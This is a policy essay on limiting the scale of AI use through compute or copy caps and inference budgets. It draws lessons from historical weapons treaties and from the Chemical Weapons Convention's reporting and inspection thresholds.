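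A cap on the number of copies has the opposite problem. A limit of 1,000 copies would exempt anyone with fewer than 250 chips today, but after two tenfold gains in copies per chip, the owner of eight chips could run 3,200 copies, which would break the limit. Negotiators could instead set the cap as a share of the world's computing capacity, which would keep small actors exempt. The permitted amount of use would still grow with the world's capacity to run a given model, which Epoch AI estimates increases by a factor of 3.4 each year.

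According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so a tenfold fall might take 12 to 17 months. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December another model needed 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Better chips, smaller models and shorter answers all reduce the cost, and each of them weakens a cap on chips. The decline may slow, because a model can probably shrink only so far before it loses general ability.

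Counting copies also requires a decision about what a copy is. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that in late 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at about 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make this the output of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would reduce the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI can already do. A treaty that limited "digital workers" would be subject to this uncertainty, whereas inspectors can at least count chips.

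### Trading scale for capability

A user doesn't have to spend computing power on more copies. A model can also reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a weaker model can match a stronger one this way. Ord's rule of thumb counts in powers of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

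If a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, that is four extra powers of ten of inference. Multiplying by 0.7 gives the equivalent of 2.8 more powers of ten of training, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations. Its actual training would still fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews that threshold, the one in a since-revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code for leading AI models, and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. Ord thinks adding inference to such thresholds would be hard because regulators would have to judge how people use a model as well as what the model is, though a limit on the scale of use requires this anyway.

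The user pays for the extra ability with fewer copies. At 100 times the usual inference, the firm in the example could run 4,000 copies instead of 400,000. Ord also gives an approximate formula for the total compute a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, C_post is the compute for training after the initial phase, d is the number of questions people ask, and I is the number of tokens per answer. Ord's rough values are 10^13 for D and 1,000 for I. Leaving C_post aside, running the model uses more compute than training it only after about 10 billion questions. Someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the compute used approached that of training.

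Long reasoning is affordable against one target but very expensive against a million. Extra inference therefore helps small actors most when a single use is enough to cause the harm. When harm is proportional to use, spending more inference on each victim leaves less capacity to reach others.

Ord argues that if open-weight models need a great deal of inference to perform at their best, the people who download them have to pay for it, which makes the models less useful and less dangerous. Epoch AI replies that these costs fall over time. At the fastest rate of decline, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. So high inference costs delay the danger, much as the lag between closed and open models does.

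#### Where extra inference stops helping

Every model's performance eventually stops improving as its user adds inference. Ord noted in the original essay that a model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord later calculated what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its cheapest, but $350 on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord suspects the data overstated the prices of OpenAI's models, but every company's agents had sharply higher hourly costs near the limit of what they could do.

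In 2026 tests, AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger token budgets on hacking tasks than testers normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less from the extra tokens. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Still, an average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10.

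AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, with length counted in hours of skilled human work. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the maximum length from about 2 hours to about 14.

Other kinds of work benefit much less from larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven tests with budgets far above the customary ones. The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects. They added only 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations and 0.3 on a test of software engineering, where the customary budget was already high. The FrontierMath result is only a rough guide because it rests on 12 problems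 and varied greatly between models. In the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Results on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack are more mixed. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues, with newer data, found that two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. One was an older model that got stuck early, and the other was Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

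AISI's explanation is that more computing power helps most where a model can check its own work. A hacking agent can see at once whether an attack succeeded and, if not, try another. Someone designing a pathogen has to wait for laboratory results, so extra computing power probably helps less there, although none of these tests measured that.

A small actor can therefore get nearly all of a model's hacking ability against one target for a few dollars. A limit on scale can't prevent that, but it can restrict how often large users repeat the attack. It does this best if it counts the total compute they spend on inference, which rises both when a user runs more copies and when each copy reasons for longer. A threshold on training compute doesn't measure either.

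### How much harm a limit avoids

A simple accounting rule combines these considerations:

harm avoided = large users' share of harm × compliance − harm shifted to others

Suppose intrusive AI monitoring does 100 units of harm a year in some country, 80 from government agencies and large firms and 20 from small users. A new limit leads the large users to cut the harm they do by 75%, which removes 60 units. Some of their former clients turn to small companies that the limit doesn't cover, which adds 15 units. The limit therefore avoids 60 − 15 = 45 units, a little under half of the total.

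In this rule, compliance means the proportion of harm that large users stop causing, which can differ from the proportion of use they give up. An army that halves its drone launches may prevent nearly all the damage if launches fall below a threshold, or only half if harm is proportional to launches. A firm can also obey a cap on chips and still cause more harm each year as its chips and models improve. Compliance is also hard to check. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

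How much harm shifts depends partly on whom the limit covers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to a forecast on Dwarkesh Podcast, open models will be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, at which point an agency would no longer need Anthropic's permission. If only firms observed the limit, agencies could take over most of the surveillance, so the limit would have to bind agencies too.

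Small users can take over much less of this use because they have too few chips. To match the firm that has 100,000 chips, 12,500 owners of eight chips each would have to run their machines at full capacity for the same purpose. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 1,250 of them could match what the firm does today.

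## Writing a rule whose breach is clear

How much harm a limit prevents depends largely on compliance, which depends partly on how negotiators word the rule. In wartime, each side tends to keep a rule only while it believes the other side is keeping it. The wording must therefore let both sides tell a breach from ordinary fighting, and neither should be able to commit one by mistake.

Enemies rarely get to discuss the details of a limit, so, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, each side usually has to guess which one the other has in mind. A failed first attempt, he added, may spoil the chance of any limit at all. The two sides are most likely to settle on a limit that stands out from the alternatives, which Schelling called a focal point. "No gas" is an example. A rule that allowed some gas would have to specify how much, where and against whom, and two enemies guessing separately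 would probably choose different answers.

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans hold better than conditional rules, which allow a weapon against some targets or in some circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer account of their framework, describes the cases behind this finding.

### Gas shells and gas cylinders

Under the International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This wording did not cover gas released in other ways, and arguably did not cover gas shells that also scattered shrapnel.

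On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine to the opposing trenches. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. France and Britain called the attack illegal, and Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. This was a correct reading of the text, but the German army had already fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Bolimów in January 1915, with no effect.

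Within months Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade, so the gap in the rule had helped destroy the rest of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by banning the use of poisonous gases in war, however they are delivered. Armies mostly avoided using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, though the better wording was only one reason.

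### "Undefended" cities

In 1907 the powers met again at The Hague and forbade bombarding undefended towns and buildings "by whatever means". But the attacker decides whether a town is undefended. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the raids were legal because Warsaw had defences. London also had defences, which gave its people little protection.

Lawyers tried to refine the rule in 1923 and made it more complicated. Under their draft, aircrews could bomb only military targets, and not even those if the attack would hit civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, aircrews could bomb a town if they reasonably presumed that the troops there were important enough to justify it. No state adopted the draft.

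Britain, France and Germany promised President Roosevelt in September 1939 that they would spare civilians. Scharre and Lamberth trace how the promise between Britain and Germany gradually broke down. Britain at first bombed German ships but no targets on land. After a German raid killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths, Britain began attacking oil, rail and factory targets in Germany. These targets were in or near cities, and British bombers were so inaccurate that in practice they bombed the cities. Germany responded with small raids on what it considered military targets, and Hitler reserved the decision on "terror attacks" for himself. German bombers then strayed over London in August 1940.

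Until then, each government could tell itself it was still attacking military targets. Nobody in London could know whether the bombs that fell there were a navigator's error or a change of policy, and the British government retaliated as if the policy had changed.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rules were clear, but they failed because a crew that obeyed them was likely to die. Maritime law required a warship to warn and search a merchant vessel, and to provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines depended on stealth, were extremely vulnerable on the surface, and had no room for another ship's crew.

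German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War, but Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913. It told Parliament and the Americans that the guns were purely defensive, while instructing captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone in February 1915, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. Germany wavered under American protests for almost two years before beginning unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

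Governments restated the old rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936 without solving the problem. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Within weeks Germany allowed exceptions, including for merchant ships that used their radios when stopped, since a radio call could bring British warships. The United States Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

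Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could have confined submarines to attacking warships. Crews could have obeyed that rule more safely, but their governments would have lost the ability to cut off an enemy's supplies by submarine.

### Expanding bullets

Another 1899 declaration banned the use in war of bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, and armies have mostly complied. The ban looks odd next to civilian practice, where police officers and hunters choose expanding bullets because they stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone behind it. The United States never joined the ban and argues that police use shows the bullets are not needlessly cruel. Its forces have not generally used them, except in hostage rescues and counterterrorism, where war and policing are hard to tell apart.

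This rule is easy to keep because an army decides whether to comply when it buys ammunition, rather than leaving the choice to frightened soldiers. An enemy can check compliance by examining a captured cartridge.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, takes a less favourable view of the ban, noting that many colonial powers argued it applied only to wars between European nations and that enforcement was weak. That is a serious qualification, but it concerns whom the ban protected, and there was little doubt about which bullets it covered.

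### Blinding lasers

When Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and an American manufacturer was preparing to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations that followed, in which Doswald-Beck took part for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

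The lasers that armies already used to measure distances and mark targets can also blind people by accident. A laser that only dazzles from far away will blind someone closer. A limit on power would therefore probably have outlawed equipment in regular use, and nobody at the Vienna conference in 1995 proposed a technical description of the weapon. The conference banned an intended use instead. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), known as Protocol IV, prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses.

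The delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". France understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose, and Britain preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the final text covers lasers for which blinding is the "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". The drafters of 1899 had left a similar gap by writing "sole object".

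Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding laser weapons. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, in Laser Focus World, reports that an American delegate opposed any such protocol in January 1995, saying the trouble for legitimate lasers would outweigh the humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the United States accepted a text that drew on its own wording and left lasers aimed at optical equipment legal. This exemption is awkward, because a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them and leaves the binoculars unharmed. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore still illegal. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

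Breaches of the protocol are hard to see. A soldier's blinding doesn't prove a breach, because the protocol exempts accidental blinding, so an accuser would need evidence such as design documents, training manuals or the Chinese sales leaflet. Even so, the United States cancelled its rifle laser in October 1995, the Chinese company apparently withdrew its product, and Scharre and Lamberth found no army that had fielded a blinding laser. A better explanation for this restraint than visibility is that lasers which dazzle temporarily remained legal and serve much the same purpose.

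### What separates the rules that held

| Rule | What an observer had to judge | Obeying it in combat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | How the gas arrived | Easy | Evaded, then abandoned |
| Undefended cities, 1907 | Whether the town had defences | Hard, because bombs missed | Failed |
| Submarine rules | Whether the crew gave warning and provided for survivors | Dangerous | Failed in both world wars |
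| Expanding bullets, 1899 | How the bullet was made | Easy | Mostly held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | What the designers intended | Easy | Held so far |

The rules that held differ from those that failed more in how easy they were to obey than in how clear they were. Governments decided about bullets and lasers in advance, while bomber crews and submarine commanders had to apply their rules under fire, with poor information. The gas declaration, which any army could have obeyed, is the exception. It had a loophole, and by spring 1915 the generals were desperate for something that might break the stalemate.

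A rule about physical features is easier to check, but new designs can escape it, as the cylinders at Ypres did. Scharre and Lamberth think that bans on new technologies last better when they refer to a weapon's intended purpose, but purpose is harder for outsiders to establish. The bullet ban avoids this trade-off because the physical feature it prohibits is also what causes the injury.

### Does simplicity cause success?

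Complete bans may work better than conditional rules only because governments accept them for weapons they hardly need. Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, and Britain proposed it again at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but other states refused both times. States agreed to conditional rules instead, which then had to restrain a weapon that navies were determined to use. The popes' ban on using crossbows against Christians was simple and had no exceptions, but European armies were using the weapon widely within decades.

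Two rules from 1980 can't show whether the simplicity of a complete ban helps it hold. States fully banned weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, and that ban has held. They only restricted the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, and Syria and Russia have since used them in populated areas. This difference appears to support complete bans, but it could also reflect demand, since many armies want incendiary weapons and hardly any want undetectable fragments.

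The Second World War is a better test. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities with explosives but not with gas, although the Italian air strategist Giulio Douhet had recommended using both on civilians. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that this was because explosives were more useful or less horrible, since the bombing didn't break morale and people on both sides abhorred it. They point to the simplicity of "no gas" and to central control of gas stocks, which kept a lost bomber crew from starting a gas war by mistake. This is fairly strong evidence for a simple line, though it comes from one war, in which leaders also expected little military gain from gas.

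Nuclear weapons show that a simple line can restrain the use of a weapon of great military value. Schelling (2005) notes in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody doubted their effectiveness, yet no state had used them in war since 1945. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. By around 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some planners thought these should escape the taboo. The taboo covered them anyway, because accepting any nuclear weapon would have left no natural place to stop.

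Fear of retaliation could also explain why states have not used nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker explanation for the American war in Vietnam or the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the opponent had none. A line at zero also rules out harmless uses. Arms controllers rejected nuclear explosions for digging canals and generating power, partly for fear that such uses would make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. Schelling admits that nobody knows whether the taboo would have recovered from a single use.

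Military value seems mostly to determine whether governments will accept a complete ban, and a simple ban is easier to keep once they have accepted it.

### The difficulty with numbers

A scale limit can't be set at zero, because it is meant to allow small amounts of use. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reprints Schelling's objection to any other number: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" The eleventh bomb does about as much harm as the tenth, so each breach of the limit seems minor.

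Counting errors make the line even less clear. Suppose two armies agree to launch no more than 1,000 AI-guided drones a month, and each can estimate the other's launches to within 20%. If the estimate is 1,100, the true number could be anywhere from about 920 to 1,375. Only an estimate above 1,200 would prove a breach, and the estimate might not exceed that even if an army launched 1,500 drones. Under a complete ban, a single wreck would prove a breach if investigators could tell that the drone was AI-guided.

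Designers can also use a numerical limit to see how much harm a weapon may do without breaking the rule. Protocol IV defines serious disability as eyesight worse than 20/200, meaning that someone cannot see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. Two specialists told the delegates that this scale measures blurring, as in cataracts, while a laser destroys parts of the retina. They recommended describing the loss of sight in words. A few delegations insisted on a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The protocol includes both the description and the figure.

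Technology can also make a numerical limit obsolete. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams. Armies now routinely breach the text by firing tracer rounds and small grenades that weigh less, but they still respect the rule's purpose by avoiding bullets meant to explode inside a body.

Numerical limits have worked better in peacetime, between few parties and for objects that are hard to hide. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of large warships held by five powers and helped restrain them for 14 years. It did not cover cruisers, destroyers or submarines, which the powers could keep building until a 1930 treaty covered them. Japan resented its smaller share and let the limits expire in 1936.

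For AI, Scharre and Lamberth suggest attaching limits to features that outsiders can see and that change slowly. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could restrict all small armed drones, whatever their software, much as Cold War treaties limited certain missiles regardless of their warheads. That would make counting easier, but it would also restrict drones that nobody was worried about.

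Some limits on scale have natural boundaries. In the Korean War the United States never bombed airbases in China, and Chinese pilots landed in North Korea on their way to attack so that their sorties would begin there. A ban on AI surveillance of a country's whole population would have a similarly recognisable boundary, unlike a cap of 50,000 people. But an agency could watch nine-tenths of the population and claim to comply, so the ban would probably also need a lower numerical cap. Disputes about the count would do less damage if exceeding that cap led to an inspection rather than an immediate accusation of a breach.

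## Counting quantities: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses quantity thresholds to trigger reporting and inspection in the chemical industry. A factory may legally handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals, but its government must report the activity, and above a higher amount inspectors may visit. The ban on chemical weapons has no minimum quantity. Separating the ban from the thresholds lets 193 states prohibit chemical weapons completely while their companies use potentially lethal chemicals to make plastics, dyes and cosmetics.

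### The general-purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention counts every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) as a chemical weapon, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

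The condition on quantity lets inspectors compare the amount of a chemical with the reason given for holding it, even though they cannot inspect intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but not a truckload. A waterworks can explain several weeks' supply of chlorine, but an army depot with the same amount and no water to treat would have a harder time.

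The criterion also covers unlisted substances. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Rautenbach and Kumar, two members of the OPCW's staff, stress that the treaty's lists exist for verification and do not define a chemical weapon. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used an unlisted nerve agent of the Novichok family, but the attack was still illegal. States added these agents in 2019, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997. Unlike the gas declaration of 1899, which failed partly because its wording did not cover a new method of delivery, the Convention covers new chemicals, although they may go unreported for years.

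The criterion does not specify how many tonnes of a chemical are too many, so the Convention adds lists and thresholds that officials can apply without judging anyone's motives.

### Three schedules, and everything else

The lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and the plant toxin ricin. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry uses them only in modest amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals have also served as weapons or precursors, but industry makes them in bulk. For example, manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics and triethanolamine to make cosmetics and cement.

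Many other chemical plants could be converted to make weapons, so large producers of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals must report too. The rule is stricter for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents.

The declaration thresholds below come from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (revised 2022). The inspection thresholds come from *Thresholds*, by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. All thresholds are annual amounts.

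| Chemicals | Example | Plant declared above | Plant open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A* | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one compound with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

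The thresholds reflect the amount of legitimate trade at least as much as the danger. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet a plant can make 29 tonnes of it a year without declaring it. A threshold of one kilogram would require declarations from a large part of the plastics industry and give inspectors more paperwork than they could handle. Member states used the same reasoning in 2002 when they agreed on minimum amounts for national totals, so that a country would not have to make a declaration just because, for example, a laboratory had imported a few grammes of a Schedule 2 chemical for research.

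#### The one-tonne ceiling

Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The chemicals must be for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Armies need small amounts of real agents to test masks, detectors and antidotes, and a total ban would have stopped that work.

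The OPCW also tracks transfers of these small amounts. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and both must notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state. States can transfer up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in medical tests, without the 30-day wait if they notify the OPCW by the time of transfer.

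One tonne is far less than a chemical war would require. The chlorine attack at Ypres alone used far more, and Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material when it joined the Convention in 2013. The ceiling therefore prevents a state from legally keeping a stockpile for a long campaign. But nerve agents are much more poisonous than chlorine, and one tonne of sarin could kill a great many people in a city. The ceiling is the closest thing in the Convention to a limit on scale, although it limits how much a state may hold rather than how much it uses.

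### Thiodiglycol, from factory to inspection

Thiodiglycol, for example, is both a chemical used in textile dyeing and a precursor of mustard gas. If a company mixes 20 tonnes of a 60% thiodiglycol solution into printing paste for textile mills, it has processed 12 tonnes under the OPCW's handbook, because the water in the solution doesn't count.

That is above the one-tonne threshold, so the company reports it to its national authority, which passes it on to the OPCW. Governments must declare past activity within 90 days of the end of the year. They must also declare the activity they expect at their plants at least 60 days before the year begins, and report any additional activity five days before it starts.

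The same thiodiglycol appears in the national totals. If the company bought it abroad, both governments must report the trade, and the OPCW compares their figures, which often disagree. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute this to causes such as clerical errors, customs officers who do not know the rules, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. Because so many mismatches have innocent causes, a mismatch is only weak evidence of diversion.

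Since 12 tonnes also exceeds the inspection threshold, the OPCW may send a team. It must give at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors check that the plant's records agree with its declaration, that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, and that no thiodiglycol has gone elsewhere. For this last check, they can compare the remaining stock with what the records imply:

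expected stock = opening stock + amount received − amount used − waste

If the company began the year with 1.0 tonne, received 12.5, used 12.0 and lost 0.1 as waste, the tank should hold 1.4 tonnes. If it holds 0.4, the company has to explain the missing tonne.

A company that processed nine tonnes would have to declare its plant but would not face routine inspection. One that processed 0.9 tonnes would not have to declare its plant, so ten such companies could process nine tonnes between them without declaring any of their plants. The chemical would still appear in the national total, because the reporting threshold for that total applies to the whole country and nine tonnes is well above it. National reporting depends on how well governments collect their own data, and the OPCW's guidelines let them choose the method.

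A similar safeguard applies to dilution. Mixtures containing 30% thiodiglycol or less are exempt, so a mill that buys weak paste has nothing to declare. But the handbook counts dilution as processing, so a company that dilutes a strong mixture into a weak one must declare it.

### What the thresholds let through

This system can detect the large supplies of ingredients, processing plants and stores of filled munitions that a state needs to fight with chemical weapons. It is much less likely to detect a small batch. A group on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, would not appear in a declaration, and the police would have to find it.

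Governments can also evade the system by making small batches. In its March 2026 *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*, Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW cited the conclusion of five European governments that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in custody with epibatidine, a highly potent toxin. The amount needed to kill one person is too small for any tonnage threshold to reveal. The act would still violate the Convention, but the evidence would come from medical samples and intelligence work.

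Inspectors visit even large plants only occasionally. The OPCW carries out around 240 industry inspections in a normal year, while several thousand plants are subject to inspection. The risk of inspection may still deter a company above the threshold from diverting chemicals.

### Inspection that does not help an enemy

Governments have reason to resist inspection because of its security risks as well as its cost. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that the other side learns how to attack. If proving compliance would require more inspection than a state can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from having fewer weapons.

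Coe and Vaynman examine the case of Iraq in the 1990s, when United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. The Iraqi government had reason to fear that what the inspectors learned would help the United States attack it. Full cooperation might have proved that Iraq complied, but it would also have exposed the government to attack. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in the great powers' competition between the world wars and in the Cold War, and think it explains why arms control is so rare.

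The Convention eases this conflict in several ways. Inspectors most often visit commercial factories, whose owners mainly worry about competitors. National totals contain no information on particular shipments or companies. The OPCW has rules on handling confidential data, and governments can send declarations through an encrypted system. During on-site analysis, a plant's operator can insist that the instrument show only whether a listed chemical is present, which keeps the rest of the recipe secret.

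The problem is harder at military sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member cannot refuse. But the inspected member can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to give access within the site, and can then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. These rules, called managed access, protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, though they also give a violator time to move a small stock.

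No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The treaty has probably avoided Coe and Vaynman's trade-off as much as solved it. Routine inspectors go to sites with few military secrets, and governments have not tested the rules for inspecting sites with many. It also helped that most armies considered chemical weapons dispensable.

### Declared stockpiles and Syria's undeclared weapons

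Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of this total in July 2023. A few countries, including North Korea, never joined the convention.

Inspectors in Syria accounted for the chemical weapons the government declared, but they could not be sure that the declaration was complete. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over its declared stocks, but OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria denied responsibility.

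The government also used chlorine, which it could own legally. The OPCW team that identifies perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria concluded that an air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. Ukraine's delegation welcomed this finding in March 2026, more than nine years after the attack. The attack clearly violated the convention under the general-purpose criterion, but counting listed chemicals could not have revealed it in advance.

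In 2021, four years after Khan Shaykhun, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty. The Convention removed most of a large arsenal from a country at war, but it did not stop the government from killing people with what it had hidden and with an ordinary industrial gas.

### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Tear gas falls almost entirely outside the counting system. The Convention classes it as a riot control agent, an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects soon pass. It lets police use such agents but bans their use "as a method of warfare". A soldier who sees a cloud of gas cannot tell what is in it and may respond with a more harmful weapon.

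States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but *The Use of Riot Control Agents* (2026), from the University of Navarra, points out that they need not declare the quantity, the means of delivery or who holds the stocks. Nobody outside a government therefore knows how much tear gas is normal for its police, and an army's growing supply would not stand out.

Ukraine accuses Russia of using such agents throughout the current war. According to its delegation's statement of March 2026, drones drop CS and CN grenades to drive soldiers out of their shelters. The practice was not widespread in 2022, but grew after Russian forces received a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, at the end of 2023. The delegation counted almost 11,000 incidents in an earlier statement and more than 12,500 in March. By November the count exceeded 14,000, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia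 to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report. Troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of the cases, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

These are small quantities of chemicals. Even if each of the 14,000 munitions had contained a kilogram, the total over nearly five years would be 14 tonnes. A single plant can make more than twice as much of a Schedule 3 chemical in one year without declaring it. Thresholds designed to detect stockpiles for gas attacks like those of 1915 are no use against thousands of grenades, each dropped on one trench. The gas also does much of its harm indirectly, by forcing soldiers into the open, where guns and explosives kill them.

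#### What the OPCW has confirmed

At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made technical assistance visits and published three reports. Each time, two laboratories analysed the samples separately. The OPCW (2024) first reported CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. In February the OPCW (2025) reported CS in all the grenades collected from dugouts at an observation post and from a resting position, and in soil and plants where they had lain. In June the OPCW (2025) also reported very low levels of CS in soil about 15 metres from a grenade and on the frame of a wrecked drone.

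None of the three reports assigned blame. OPCW staff explained that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

Ukraine then conducted its own investigation of one attack, on 20 September 2024, with technical help from the OPCW, and sent the results to all member states on 17 November 2026. According to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), by Meanwhile in Ukraine, the investigators concluded that a small commercial drone dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade on a border guards' post near the village of Illinka. They attributed the attack to Russian forces, based partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

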